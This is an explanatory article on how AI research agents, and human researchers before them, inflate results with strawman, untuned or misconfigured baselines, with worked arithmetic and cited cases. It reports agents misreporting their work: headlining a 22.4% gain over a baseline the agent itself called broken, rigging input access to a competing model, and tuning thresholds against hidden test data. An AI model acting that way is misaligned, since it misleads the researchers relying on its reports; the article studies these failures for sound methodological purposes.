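# Weak, untuned and misconfigured baselines in experiments run by AI research agents

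## What a baseline is for, and how a weak one inflates a result

In machine learning, a baseline is an existing or simpler method that researchers compare with a new one. They usually train both methods on the same data, score both on a test set (examples not used in training) and report the difference as the gain. A researcher can increase that difference by improving the new method or, unintentionally, by running the baseline badly. A baseline is weak if it scores below what a competent attempt with equal resources would have reached, so some or all of the gain over it may come from the baseline's low score rather than from a better method.

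Human researchers have made this mistake in many fields, and research agents now make it too. These agents are language models that plan experiments, write and run the code, and report the results with little human help. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, collected 800 agent runs and describe one that shows the problem. The agent had to forecast the energy load of heating and cooling systems and test whether a light, interpretable model could beat a deep network. It downloaded a real dataset, split it correctly by time, and trained an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) as the baseline for two generalised additive models, which add up one simple curve per input. The smaller of the two additive models beat the LSTM by 22.4%.

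The LSTM had learned almost nothing. Its R-squared, a measure that is 1 for perfect forecasts and about 0 for always forecasting the average, was 0.076, and the agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical. The 22.4% was calculated correctly, but it compares the new method with a network that failed to train. The agent wrote in its own review section that the baseline was almost certainly broken, yet still opened the abstract with the 22.4%. In this run, the deep network was the baseline and the simple model was the new method. Any kind of model can be a baseline, because the term refers to a model's role in the comparison.

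### The baseline as a control

A baseline is a score to beat, but it is also "an experimental control", as Bista (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. In a drug trial, the control group gets everything except the drug, so doctors can credit the drug with the difference. A baseline should likewise get everything except the new idea, including the same data, computing time and care. If it gets less, the gap in scores mixes the effect of the idea with the effect of the extra resources, and nobody can separate the two from the results table alone.

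*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve learning algorithms by editing the code in a repository, has an unusually clean control. For tasks that involve training, the baseline is the repository's original code, run with the same procedure, hardware, twelve-hour budget and fixed evaluator. Only the source code differs, so any improvement can be attributed to the agent's changes. The benchmark doesn't use published scores as the baseline because they may come from methods tuned on a different evaluation. The comparison shows only whether the agent's code beats the original, not how a human expert would have done.

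"The same care" mostly means tuning. A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training rather than learned from the data, such as the learning rate (how large a correction the model makes at each step) or the number of passes through the training data. Tuning means trying several values and keeping those that score best on data held back for the purpose. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the amount of computing, used for this search. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, warns that a baseline can be weak simply because researchers selected its settings by a different procedure from the one they used for the new method. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) goes further and asks researchers to seek the best possible performance from every method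 they run, including baselines.

### Which comparison supports which claim

A trivial predictor is a rule with no fitted parameters beyond a constant. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard examples of always predicting the most common class or always predicting the training average. Beating a trivial predictor supports only the claim that the model has learned something, so *The Dutch Draw* (2022) treats it as a minimum that any developed model should obviously exceed.

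Even when the baseline is a constant prediction, the choice of constant matters. *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (2017) compared models that predict people's stress and happiness with two baselines, the average over the whole population and a separate constant for each person. The models looked useful against the population average but did little or no better than the personal constant. People differed a good deal from one another but rather little from their own usual state, so a model could beat the population average just by picking up who tends to be stressed.

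A simple baseline is a well-known method that takes little compute, such as a linear model or a tree ensemble (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees). Beating it supports the claim that the new method's extra complexity is worthwhile. Unlike the trivial predictor, a simple baseline learns from the data, and it can be hard to beat. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019) advises researchers to run one before they try anything complex, and to prefer the simpler method in a tie. For work on tuning algorithms, Eimer and colleagues suggest giving plain random search two, four or ten times the resources to see how much it needs to match the tuning algorithm. That multiple shows how much extra hardware random search would need to do as well.

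A state-of-the-art comparison tests a new method against the best existing methods of similar complexity. It supports the claim that the new method improves on what the field already has. Reviewers who assessed machine-learning papers for *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (2018) disagreed comparatively often about whether a paper had included a representative state-of-the-art baseline, so an agent choosing one can't assume that researchers agree on which methods qualify.

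An ablation removes one component of the new method, keeps the rest fixed and measures how the score changes. It supports the claim that the component contributes to the score. It cannot replace the other comparisons, because the full method can score two points higher than the version without the component and still score lower than a linear model.

The right baselines depend on the claim. Bista's example is a learning method designed to avoid safety violations. As expected, it will commit fewer violations than a standard method with no safety constraint. The informative baselines are other methods with a safety mechanism, including a plain rule-based controller.

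### How an agent gets from a question to a results table

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and a control loop. In the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agent received a research question and an empty workspace and went through six stages: planning, literature search, execution, analysis, writing and a review of its own report. Besides the report, it left run artifacts, which are the code, logs, data files and intermediate results.

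The agent makes decisions about the baseline at several stages of this process. During planning, it chooses what to compare against. During the literature search, it may find the baseline's published score and official code, or miss them. During execution, it writes or downloads the code, sets the hyperparameters and runs the baseline, usually alongside the new method. During analysis and writing, it puts the two scores in a table and words the claim. A poor choice at any of these stages can carry through to the table, where the resulting score looks like any other.

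Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, describe one such system in enough detail to see where the baseline gets its settings. The execution phase has four stages:

1. The agent builds a minimal working prototype.
2. It tunes hyperparameters such as the learning rate, in order to turn the prototype into a solid baseline.
3. It carries out the research idea on top of that tuned baseline.
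4. It runs ablations.

In each stage, the model writes a plan and a script, the system runs the script, and the model then repairs scripts that crashed or refines those that worked. At the end of a stage, a language model picks the best version as the starting point for the next.

The system's prototype stage ends when the code runs. The tuning stage ends when the training curves settle and the code has run on at least two datasets. The research and ablation stages end when the computing budget runs out. None of these rules requires comparing the baseline's score with scores others have obtained for the same method, so a baseline that settles at a poor score can pass. The search can then keep improving the new method until the budget runs out. This is an inference from the design and doesn't show how often the system's baselines are weak.

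People can do part of the work of setting up a baseline for the agent. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one mode in which the agent starts from a human-supplied template that reproduces a training run of a popular algorithm, and another in which the agent writes its own starting code. The template provides a working baseline but ties the experiment to the template's topic. Without a template, the agent has more freedom, but the quality of the baseline depends on the agent's code.

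### The arithmetic of a measured gain

Suppose that higher scores are better, and fix a budget of data, computing and tuning for each method. Let M be the best score that the new method can reach within the budget, and B the best score that the baseline can reach. The experiment observes neither. It yields m and b, the scores that the two methods got in the runs that actually took place. Then

m − b = (M − B) + (B − b) − (M − m)

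This holds because M and B cancel on the right-hand side. M − B is the real gain. B − b is the baseline's shortfall from being run badly, and M − m is the new method's own shortfall, which reduces the measured gain.

Suppose two methods are equally good, with M = B = 84. The agent works hard on the new method and gets m = 83.5, but runs the baseline once with unsuitable settings and gets b = 80. The table shows a gain of 3.5 points, which is the true difference of 0, plus the baseline's shortfall of 4, minus the new method's shortfall of 0.5.

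| Case | M | B | m | b | Real gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal methods, weak baseline | 84 | 84 | 83.5 | 80 | 0 | 3.5 |
| New method worse, weak baseline | 84 | 85 | 83.5 | 80 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Equal methods, equal shortfalls | 84 | 84 | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| New method better but badly run | 86 | 84 | 82 | 84 | 2 | −2 |

A reader who sees only m and b cannot tell the first two cases apart, although in one of them the new method is worse than the baseline. Nobody knows M and B, but a fair comparison requires only that the two shortfalls be about the same size. Treating the method and the baseline equally is the practical way to aim for this, though methods differ in how much they gain from the same tuning.

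Outsiders can also test a claimed gain by rerunning the baseline more carefully within the same budget. Any increase in the baseline's score, b, reduces the gain by the same amount. In the heating-and-cooling run, if the LSTM could have reached an R-squared of 0.6 on that dataset, its score was more than 0.5 too low, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Repeating the same experiment doesn't remove the illusory gain of 3.5 points. If each method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the agent averages five runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.32 points. The gain is about eleven times as large, so it would easily pass a significance test. A significant result would show that the two averages differ, whatever the cause.

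A comparison can also mislead when every number in the table is sound, if the agent left out a stronger baseline. Suppose the new method reaches its best score, m = M = 84, and the baseline reaches its own, b = B = 80. The gain over that baseline is a real 4 points. But if an ordinary tree ensemble, which the agent never ran, would have scored C = 85, then the new method's gain over the best available comparator is M − C = (M − B) − (C − B) = 4 − 5 = −1. More care with the baseline the agent did run would not have revealed this.

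### Four faults

Comparisons go wrong in this way through four faults, and one experiment can have several at once:

- A strawman baseline lacks inputs, data or compute that the new method receives, whether or not anyone intended it.
- An untuned baseline runs on default or little-searched settings, while the new method's settings come from a search.
- A misconfigured baseline runs, but not as its authors designed it, because of wrong settings, too little training, a faulty set-up or an outdated reference implementation (the code that stands for an existing method in the comparison).
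- A missing simple baseline is the obvious cheap method that nobody ran.

Withholding resources from a baseline, neglecting to tune it and misconfiguring it all increase B − b. Omitting a simple baseline doesn't change B − b, but it leaves C unreported.

These four faults are easy to confuse with test-data leakage, random noise and ordinary code bugs, but they lie in the choice or treatment of the baseline and persist however often the agent repeats the run. Leakage lets information from the test set into training, which inflates the score of any method it reaches. Noise moves scores up or down and shrinks with repetition, and a code bug can occur anywhere in the experiment. Fei and colleagues also label leakage, execution faults and missing baselines separately in their catalogue of agent failures. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), on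 methods for solving the equations of fluid flow, distinguishes weak baselines, which make individual results too favourable, from reporting biases, which keep unfavourable results out of print.

A bug that is only in the baseline's code counts as misconfiguration rather than as an ordinary bug. Like a wrong learning rate, it worsens the baseline's score, b, and inflates the reported gain.

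## Denying the baseline what the new method gets

A baseline is a strawman when it lacks something that the new method receives and the report credits the resulting difference to the method. The missing item may be an input, training data, compute or a pretrained component (a reused part that was trained beforehand). Comparing models with unequal resources is fine if the report discloses the inequality and claims only what the comparison supports.

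### The building-energy run

Fei and colleagues document a clear case in which an agent running minimax-m3 compared LightGBM, a tree ensemble, with a two-layer LSTM for forecasting a building's energy use. LightGBM's forecasts were off by 5.95% on average and the LSTM's by 48.79%. The agent reported that LightGBM won by a factor of 8.2 and concluded that "deep sequence models are not necessary."

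Only LightGBM received past energy use, with values from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier, along with rolling means. The LSTM received air temperature, dew temperature, cooling and heating degree hours (which measure how far the outdoor temperature is above or below a set value), two encodings of the time of day and a marker for working hours. A comment in the agent's code reads "the lag/rolling go to the shallow model only."

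The agent later ran SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's predictions, and found that the most important input was energy use one hour earlier. The LSTM never had this input, though as a sequence model it could easily have used it.

The agent had changed the model and the inputs at the same time, and it ran only two of the four possible combinations:

| Average error | Without past energy use | With past energy use |
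|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | not run | 5.95% |
| LSTM | 48.79% | not run |

Let E be the error that the LSTM would have had with past energy use. Then

48.79 − 5.95 = (48.79 − E) + (E − 5.95)

The left side is the reported gap of 42.84 percentage points. The first bracket is how much the LSTM would gain from past energy use. The second is the tree model's advantage when both models have that data, and the agent's conclusion depends only on this second bracket. The tree model would lead by 1.05 points if E were 7 and trail by 0.95 if E were 5. The SHAP result suggests that the first bracket is large, but it describes the tree model, so it can't be used to find E.

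The experiment still supports one finding, that LightGBM, given recent energy use, forecast this dataset with an average error of 5.95%. If the building's operator can tolerate errors of, say, 10%, that might even show that a deep model is unnecessary for that particular job, but the argument would rest on the operator's requirement and not on the LSTM's results. The experiment doesn't support using the factor of 8.2 to compare the two kinds of model, or the general claim about deep sequence models.

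A fair rerun would take five steps:

1. Fix how far ahead the forecast reaches, and use only values known when the forecast is made. A forecast for the same hour tomorrow can't use the energy use one hour before it, so both models would lose that input.
2. Give both models past energy use. The LSTM doesn't need the same columns as the tree model. It can read the previous 168 hours as a sequence, which contains the same lagged values.
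3. Run both models without past energy use as well, to complete the table and show how much that input is worth to each.
4. Use the same training and test periods, tune both models with similar effort, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
5. Add a forecast that simply repeats the last known value, because the SHAP result suggests it could be hard to beat.

The rerun might still favour the tree model.

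### Other comparisons with unequal resources

In another run that Fei and colleagues describe, the extra resource was model size. An agent running deepseek-v4-pro tested whether wavelets, which split an image into frequency bands, help a network detect objects. It reported a 9.8-fold improvement on a detection score that runs from 0 to 1. The wavelet network had 1.5 times as many parameters as the standard one and was 2.1 times slower. The agent disclosed both facts as minor caveats but still credited the wavelets with the improvement. To test that claim, it would have needed to compare the wavelet network with a standard one of the same size.

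Both scores, 0.1495 and 0.0152, were also far below the 0.5 that Fei and colleagues expect a usable detector to exceed comfortably. The baseline's 0.0152 was so close to zero that a small absolute change in it would greatly change the ratio between the two scores.

In a third run, an agent running gemini-3.5-flash compared its own controller, a program that keeps a system on target by reacting to errors, with a baseline controller. A controller's gain sets how strongly it reacts, and the agent gave its own controller three times the baseline's peak gain. A better result could therefore come from the stronger response, from the agent's rule for adjusting the gain, or from both. Finding out which would require a run in which both controllers have the same peak gain.

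Human researchers have also credited new methods with gains that came from extras. Bista cites 2020 work by Engstrom and colleagues on policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, which found that details of the code could account for a substantial part of the apparent gains. One influential detail is rescaling the program's observations to a standard range. If the new algorithm's code does this and the old algorithm's code doesn't, the effect of the rescaling looks like an effect of the new algorithm. These extras were small pieces of code rather than additional data or compute, but the gains were misattributed in the same way.

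A closer parallel for unequal inputs in human research comes from active feature acquisition, in which a model chooses which measurements to acquire before it makes a prediction. Some methods have a fixed budget, while others weigh accuracy against cost and can acquire more measurements when the gain seems worth it. *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for these methods, evaluates the two settings separately because they have different objectives. Nearly all earlier studies broke at least one of the benchmark's fairness rules, most often the rule against mixing these settings. Unequal comparisons were therefore common, but this does not show how much of any published gain they explain.

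### Tests for equal treatment

A researcher can check whether two models get the same inputs by listing everything each one reads during training and prediction. If an item appears on only one list, the researcher should either give it to the other model or state the difference in the claim. In the building-energy run, two lines of code would have revealed the difference. The inputs can differ in format if they contain the same information, so a sequence of past values and a set of columns computed from them can count as equal.

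Both models should also train on the same data, including any examples that the researcher generated, bought or borrowed from another dataset. Pretrained components need a separate check because their training data doesn't appear in the experiment's files. *AFABench* handles this by building all methods in one framework with shared parts. Several of its methods use the same pretrained network for incomplete inputs, so a better version of that network can't favour only one of them.

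An agent can also be given the rule in advance. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for research agents, includes a task on making a classifier's errors more equal across groups such as sex and race. The prompt lets the agent change the networks and the training procedure if comparisons keep "similar capacity, training budget, and data access." This rule includes model size and would apply to the wavelet network. But the prompt doesn't define "similar", so an agent could still decide that 1.5 times the parameters is close enough.

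Compute is the hardest resource to equalise because it has no single unit. *LLMZero* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to search for good training strategies, and compares it with a general-purpose agent doing the same job. The agent used between six and nine iterations per task. When capped at eight, LLMZero still matched or beat the agent on all four tasks, so extra iterations can't explain its results.

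In the uncapped runs, LLMZero used more training time than the agent but spent 73 times less on calls to language models. Which system is the better choice could reasonably depend on whether a user is shorter of graphics processors or of money for those calls. The researchers also plotted the best score so far against cumulative GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour), so readers can compare the methods at any GPU-hour budget in the plot.

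Even within one field, the obvious measure of training can mislead. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its own actions. Some algorithms store old experience and train on it many times, while others discard it quickly, so two algorithms could make the same number of training updates after very different amounts of interaction with the environment. Bista therefore warns against reporting only the number of updates. Researchers should also report the amount of interaction and how often each algorithm reuses old data.

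### When unequal treatment is legitimate

Sometimes the extra resource is the contribution. A researcher testing whether past energy use improves forecasts has to withhold it from the baseline. The fair comparison is then an ablation, here the same model with and without that input.

*Large Discovery Models* (2026) sets a good example for experiments with research agents. The proposed system adds an explicit value model, which estimates how promising a candidate is, to a language model that runs experiments. The researchers left the value model out of the baseline and tried to make the rest as capable as possible. They gave the baseline agent its full record of experiments and a short instruction to check earlier hypotheses before planning the next step. They wanted a strong opponent "rather than a straw man", and the agent did work through several coherent phases of research.

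Sometimes the baseline can't accept the extra resource. A method that reads only tables of numbers, for instance, can't use a written report. The researcher can restrict both methods to the table, which tests how well each uses the same information, or let the new method read the report, which compares the two complete systems. Both comparisons are useful, and a paper can include both.

Some methods in *AFABench* learn their own predictor together with the rule for choosing measurements, while others need a ready-made one. The benchmark first gives every method the same external predictor, which isolates the choice of measurements, and then evaluates each method with its own predictor where one exists. A baseline that lacks an input only because nobody added the code should not be described as unable to accept it. For example, the LSTM in the building-energy run could have taken past energy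 use with a change to its list of inputs.

Giving every system the same compute budget can itself be unfair. *EngiAgent* (2026) compares several systems of language-model agents on engineering problems and gives all of them the same numerical solver. It doesn't set a common compute budget, on the grounds that the systems' designs differ so much that this would penalise some of them. Each system runs in its recommended configuration, and the researchers report its running time, token use (the amount of text the model processes) and cost. This setup is reasonable for a claim about how the systems perform when used as their designers intended. It can't show that one design is better at a given cost unless the better system is also cheaper or the researchers run the systems at several budgets.

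A default configuration is the right baseline when the claim is about ordinary use. If a new library is supposed to give better results straight after installation, the existing library should run on its defaults, because a new user would get those. The new library must also run on its defaults, and its developers must finalize them before seeing the test results.

One baseline in the *LLMZero* experiments is a configuration that a practitioner would use. On a set of science questions called WildSci, it scored 53.2%, slightly below the 53.6% of the model before any additional training. LLMZero reached 58.5%. The 5.3-point lead is a fair measure of the gain for someone who would otherwise use the practitioner's configuration. It is weaker evidence that changing the settings during training is better than keeping them fixed, since a better fixed configuration might exist. For that comparison,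 the researchers also ran random and grid searches over fixed settings, and LLMZero beat those on every task.

Unequal treatment can also hurt the new method. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent one phase of its work improving an image classifier. After 100 epochs (passes through the training data), its best new design reached 77.91% accuracy and the baseline 77.65%, a gain of 0.26 points. The team also trained the baseline for 300 epochs, which brought it to 79.00%. It did not do the same for the new design because the gain seemed too small to justify another week of computing.

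The fair comparison is between the two scores at 100 epochs. A table of each design's best score would show the new one 1.09 points behind, but it had only a third of the baseline's training. The longer training raised the baseline's score by 1.35 points, about five times the gain from the agent's redesign. If the team had trained only the new design for longer and its score had risen as much, most of the reported improvement would have come from training time.

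### Whether intent matters

Fei and colleagues call the building-energy comparison "rigged" and write that the agent deliberately removed past energy use from the LSTM's inputs. Yet they classify weak baselines under shallow reasoning rather than under problems of scientific integrity, which include confirmation bias and gaming a metric. The code comment shows that the agent knew it was giving the models different inputs, but not that it wanted the LSTM to lose.

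The LSTM's handicap could plausibly be accidental. A tree model reads one row of data at a time, so a programmer has to add past values as extra columns. An LSTM reads a sequence and can find patterns over time without those columns. An agent following this convention might reserve the columns for the tree model and then accidentally leave energy use out of the LSTM's sequence. This is conjecture, but the comment fits it as well as it fits a deliberate handicap.

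One-sided comparisons can also arise from the way a system searches. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent that starts from an existing paper and keeps editing the code until it beats that paper's method. The system has no way to check theoretically why an edit works. If selection depends only on the score, an edit that raises it by giving the method more training would be accepted just like one that improves the method itself. The search could therefore produce a strawman baseline without being designed to.

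If an agent handicapped one baseline on purpose, a reader has reason to distrust the rest of its report. Intent may also affect the remedy. A clear instruction could correct a misunderstanding, but it might only teach a deceptive agent to leave out the comment that revealed the handicap.

The agent's reason doesn't change the result, though. The LSTM lacked the same information either way, and the error E remains unknown. Readers can check a list of inputs far more easily than a motive, and a definition that required proof of intent would exclude most of the cases in this section. The term "strawman" should therefore describe the experiment, whatever the agent intended. An accusation of rigging needs separate evidence, such as a plan in the logs to make the baseline lose.

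## Tuning the new method and not the baseline

An experiment that tries a hundred settings for the new method and one for the baseline leaves the baseline untuned. This treats the two methods unequally, even if they get the same data, inputs and hardware. An agent can do this without deciding to, because it ordinarily tunes only the method it is trying to improve.

### How the working loop tunes one side

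A common version of the loop looks like this:

1. The agent runs the baseline once, with the settings that came with the code, and notes the score.
2. It writes a first version of the new method and runs it.
3. It changes something in the new method, such as the learning rate, the number of layers or the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce).
4. It runs the changed version, keeps it if the score improved and discards it otherwise.
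5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.
6. It reports the best score from the loop next to the score from step 1.

Every pass through steps 3 and 4 is a tuning trial for the new method, even if the agent doesn't think of it as tuning. The baseline gets only one trial. If the agent finds a better learning rate on its fortieth pass, that rate might help the baseline just as much, but the loop has no step for rerunning the baseline with it.

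Much of what agents do in this loop is tuning. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents twelve hours and eight GPUs per run to beat the best published model on each of 20 scientific benchmarks. They sorted the runs of three of the agents by strategy. Hyperparameter tuning was the most common strategy for all three, used in 56% of runs by Claude Opus, 48% by Gemini and 44% by Codex.

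The largest gain in that study came when Claude Opus cut a power-grid model's error by 64.4%. It added a loss term based on the evaluation metric, raised the weight of an existing loss term from 0.1 to 0.3, and changed the learning rate's decay schedule. The added term is arguably an idea, but the weight and the schedule are settings that could have been tuned in the published model too. The 64.4% figure doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

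This is fine for Zhong and colleagues' purpose of testing whether agents can raise the scores at all, and they credit the gains to engineering rather than insight. But it would be a mistake to quote 64.4% as a measure of how much the new loss term helps.

Some harnesses push agents further towards late, intensive tuning. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the agent to establish a working baseline, run cheap trials to find the settings that matter most, and tune those around the best configuration once gains stall. In another version, a language model grades how well each program version was tuned, and the harness rewards strong tuning only in the later part of the search. By then the best configuration will usually be the agent's modified method, so the agent tunes that. This makes sense if the goal is the highest score, but the extra tuning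 widens the gap between the modified method and the original if someone later uses the same run to compare them.

The AI Scientist-v2 at least tunes its baseline before it starts on the research idea, but the baseline and the new method can still get very different numbers of trials.

### What a hundred trials are worth

Take a single method and suppose that its possible configurations differ in their true scores. Let the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and let the default be an average configuration. The expected best of n random configurations is then

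average + 0.5 × e(n)

where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, e(n) is about 2.51.

| Trials | e(n) | Expected points above the default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

An agent could therefore copy the baseline, rename the copy, tune it for 100 trials and report an expected gain of 1.25 points over the original. A hundred trials is realistic, since *FML-bench* gives each agent 100 optimization steps per run.

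The returns from tuning fall quickly, so a few trials on the baseline can remove most of the distortion. Ten trials bring 0.77 points. An agent that spent ten trials on the baseline and 100 on the new method would therefore cut the illusory gain from 1.25 points to 0.48.

The calculation depends on its assumptions. A popular method's default has often already been tuned by someone, which puts it above average and makes the illusory gain smaller, but a default chosen for a very different dataset may be below average. Agents also build on the best configuration so far instead of drawing configurations at random, which can be faster than random search or can get stuck.

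These 1.25 points come from a better configuration, so the advantage persists however many seeds the agent uses. This makes them different from seed noise, the variation between runs of the same configuration that start from different random numbers. If an agent ran one configuration 100 times and reported the best run, that score would also be above average, but the advantage would disappear in a rerun with a new seed.

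In practice a search selects for both real differences between configurations and lucky seeds. Suppose the real differences and the seed noise both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the agent runs each of 100 configurations once. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the best is expected to be 1.77 points above average. Half of the variance is noise, so rerunning the winning configuration with fresh seeds would remove only about 0.89 points of this illusory gain. The other 0.89 comes from tuning and would remain.

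### The best score as a curve

A results table usually gives one score per method and hides how many trials it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. They use scores on validation data, the examples that researchers hold back for tuning. The plot needs no extra runs. A researcher who has already run N random trials can estimate the expected best of any smaller number n:

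expected best of n = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of the N trials that scored at most v. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n score at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n score less than v gives the probability that the best score is exactly v.

Suppose four trials scored 70, 72, 74 and 80. For n = 1 the formula gives their average, 74. For n = 2 it weights the scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, which gives an expected best of 76. For n = 4 the expected best is about 78.

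That last value is below 80, the best score in the four trials, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once and so can miss the best one. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimator is biased, found that it tends to underestimate, and derived an unbiased alternative. For n = 2, the alternative averages the better score over all six pairs of different trials, which gives 76.7 instead of 76. The correction matters most when n is close to N.

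Dodge and colleagues tested their method on sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network. The best network scored 40.5% and the best linear model 39.8%, so an ordinary results table would rank the network first. On the curves, logistic regression is ahead for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the network is ahead after that. A claim that either model is better therefore needs to state the tuning budget.

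Dodge and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how much tuning lay behind published scores. One paper had introduced a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, and reported that its new model beat three baselines. With random search, the simplest baseline needed about two trials to reach its published accuracy, while the new model needed about 20. With larger budgets, every model improved substantially on its published score, and the ranking changed with the budget. The original paper didn't report how the models were tuned, and the estimates depend on the search ranges that Dodge and colleagues chose, so they only suggest how much tuning each model received.

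### Counting trials in agents' logs

With agents there is less need to guess, because the code and logs often show how many trials the new method and the baseline each got. In the controller run mentioned earlier, the agent gave its own controller three times the baseline's peak gain. That controller was a fuzzy controller, which sets its gain by blending between rules, in this case governed by six constants. According to Fei and colleagues, the agent tested the default configuration and 14 random combinations from small lists of values, then kept the one with the best score. No baseline received equal tuning effort.

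The default was one of the 15 configurations, so the winner could not score below it on the selection measure. Under the normal model above, the best of 15 should beat an average configuration by 1.74 standard deviations. The fuzzy controller also had the higher peak gain, so its final score reflects both the extra tuning and the higher gain, along with anything the fuzzy rules contributed. The agent could have addressed both advantages by testing 15 settings of the baseline controller under the same limit on peak gain.

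Fei and colleagues classify this run under a pattern they call local optimization of the search space, which they found established in 96 of their 800 runs and partly present in 119 more. The pattern covers agents that adjust a few settings instead of considering a broader change, so these figures don't count untuned baselines.

The tuning was even more lopsided in a run by an agent using glm-5.2. The agent trained tree ensembles on three datasets and then searched for the best decision threshold, the score above which a classifier outputs "yes". It called the task's evaluation service 128 times, each time reading back a candidate threshold's accuracy on the hidden test data. Fei and colleagues conclude that the reported margin over the published state of the art was largely an artifact of this calibration.

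This is mainly test-data leakage, since the hidden test answers guided the choice of thresholds. Choosing them on held-out training data would have removed the leak, but the agent would still have spent 128 trials on its own method and none on the competing one, whose score came from a publication. The competing method had presumably been tuned before publication, though the agent's run doesn't show how much.

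Tuning only one side is legitimate when the experiment tests tuning itself. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) measures how well agents tune on 30 tasks from published code repositories, and scores them against a fixed configuration. In its longer-running version, the reference score is the median of three runs of that configuration, which reduces seed noise without tuning the reference. A gain over the reference is evidence that the agent tunes well, not that a new method is better.

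### The record in human research

Human researchers had the same problem long before agents did. Dodge and colleagues cite 2018 work by Melis and colleagues as evidence that a gain can come purely from more intensive tuning. Melis and colleagues tuned an LSTM language model with 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimization, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next settings. Dodge and colleagues also cite a large 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by trying to fool a second network. It is one of a group of re-examinations in which competing methods performed comparably, with none clearly better than the others or even than the baselines.

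In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) carefully set up and reran an old recommender-system method, matrix factorization, on MovieLens 10M, a dataset of film ratings on which researchers had reported five years of steady progress. Matrix factorization is the standard baseline. It describes each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The score is the root mean square error of the predicted ratings, so lower is better.

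| Method | Published error | Error when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, ordinary training | 0.8256 and 0.803, under two names | 0.7720 |
| Matrix factorization, Bayesian training | 0.8197 | 0.7633 |
| MRMA, the best of the new methods | 0.7634 | not rerun |

In the published figures, MRMA beat the Bayesian baseline by 0.0563. After the rerun it trailed by 0.0001, so the baseline's poor set-up accounted for all of the apparent gain. Adding extensions about a decade old lowered the baseline's error further, to 0.7485. Rendle and colleagues accept that the new methods might also improve with more careful tuning, so their result shows that the published ranking was unreliable, not that the new methods are worse.

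The published papers followed what most people would call good practice. Many reported standard deviations, and one gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, which later improved by 0.056. Searching over hyperparameters was also common. Rendle and colleagues suspect that the searches covered the wrong ranges, and that the people running the baselines missed choices that an experienced user makes without thinking, such as centring the data, shuffling it or stopping training early. If they are right, counting search trials would not have exposed the problem.

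They contrast this with the Netflix Prize, which offered a reward for cutting the error of Netflix's own recommender by 10%. The reward gave contestants a reason to run old methods better, and they did. As different teams worked on basic matrix factorization, its reported error on the contest's public test ratings fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985 with no change to the basic model. That drop of 0.0109 is slightly larger than the leading entry's improvement of 0.0096 between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes.

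### Optimizers, and where the question stands

The best recent evidence concerns optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and many papers have claimed that a new one trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) showed how much of this speedup could come from a poorly tuned baseline. Several of those papers took their AdamW settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

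A new optimizer's speedup over a tuned baseline is its speedup over the untuned baseline divided by the speedup from tuning. If it is twice as fast as an untuned AdamW, and tuning would also make AdamW twice as fast, the new optimizer is no faster than tuned AdamW.

To find the real differences, they tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by the same procedure:

1. Start from settings close to those in the paper that proposed the optimizer.
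2. Take one hyperparameter, try every value on a grid and hold the others fixed.
3. Keep a new value if it lowers the validation loss by more than 0.003.
4. Go through all the hyperparameters again and again until no single change helps.

They repeated this for three model sizes and several amounts of training data. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so they predicted good settings with formulas fitted to the results from smaller models. For AdamW, they checked the prediction against a full search, and the final losses were within 0.003 of each other.

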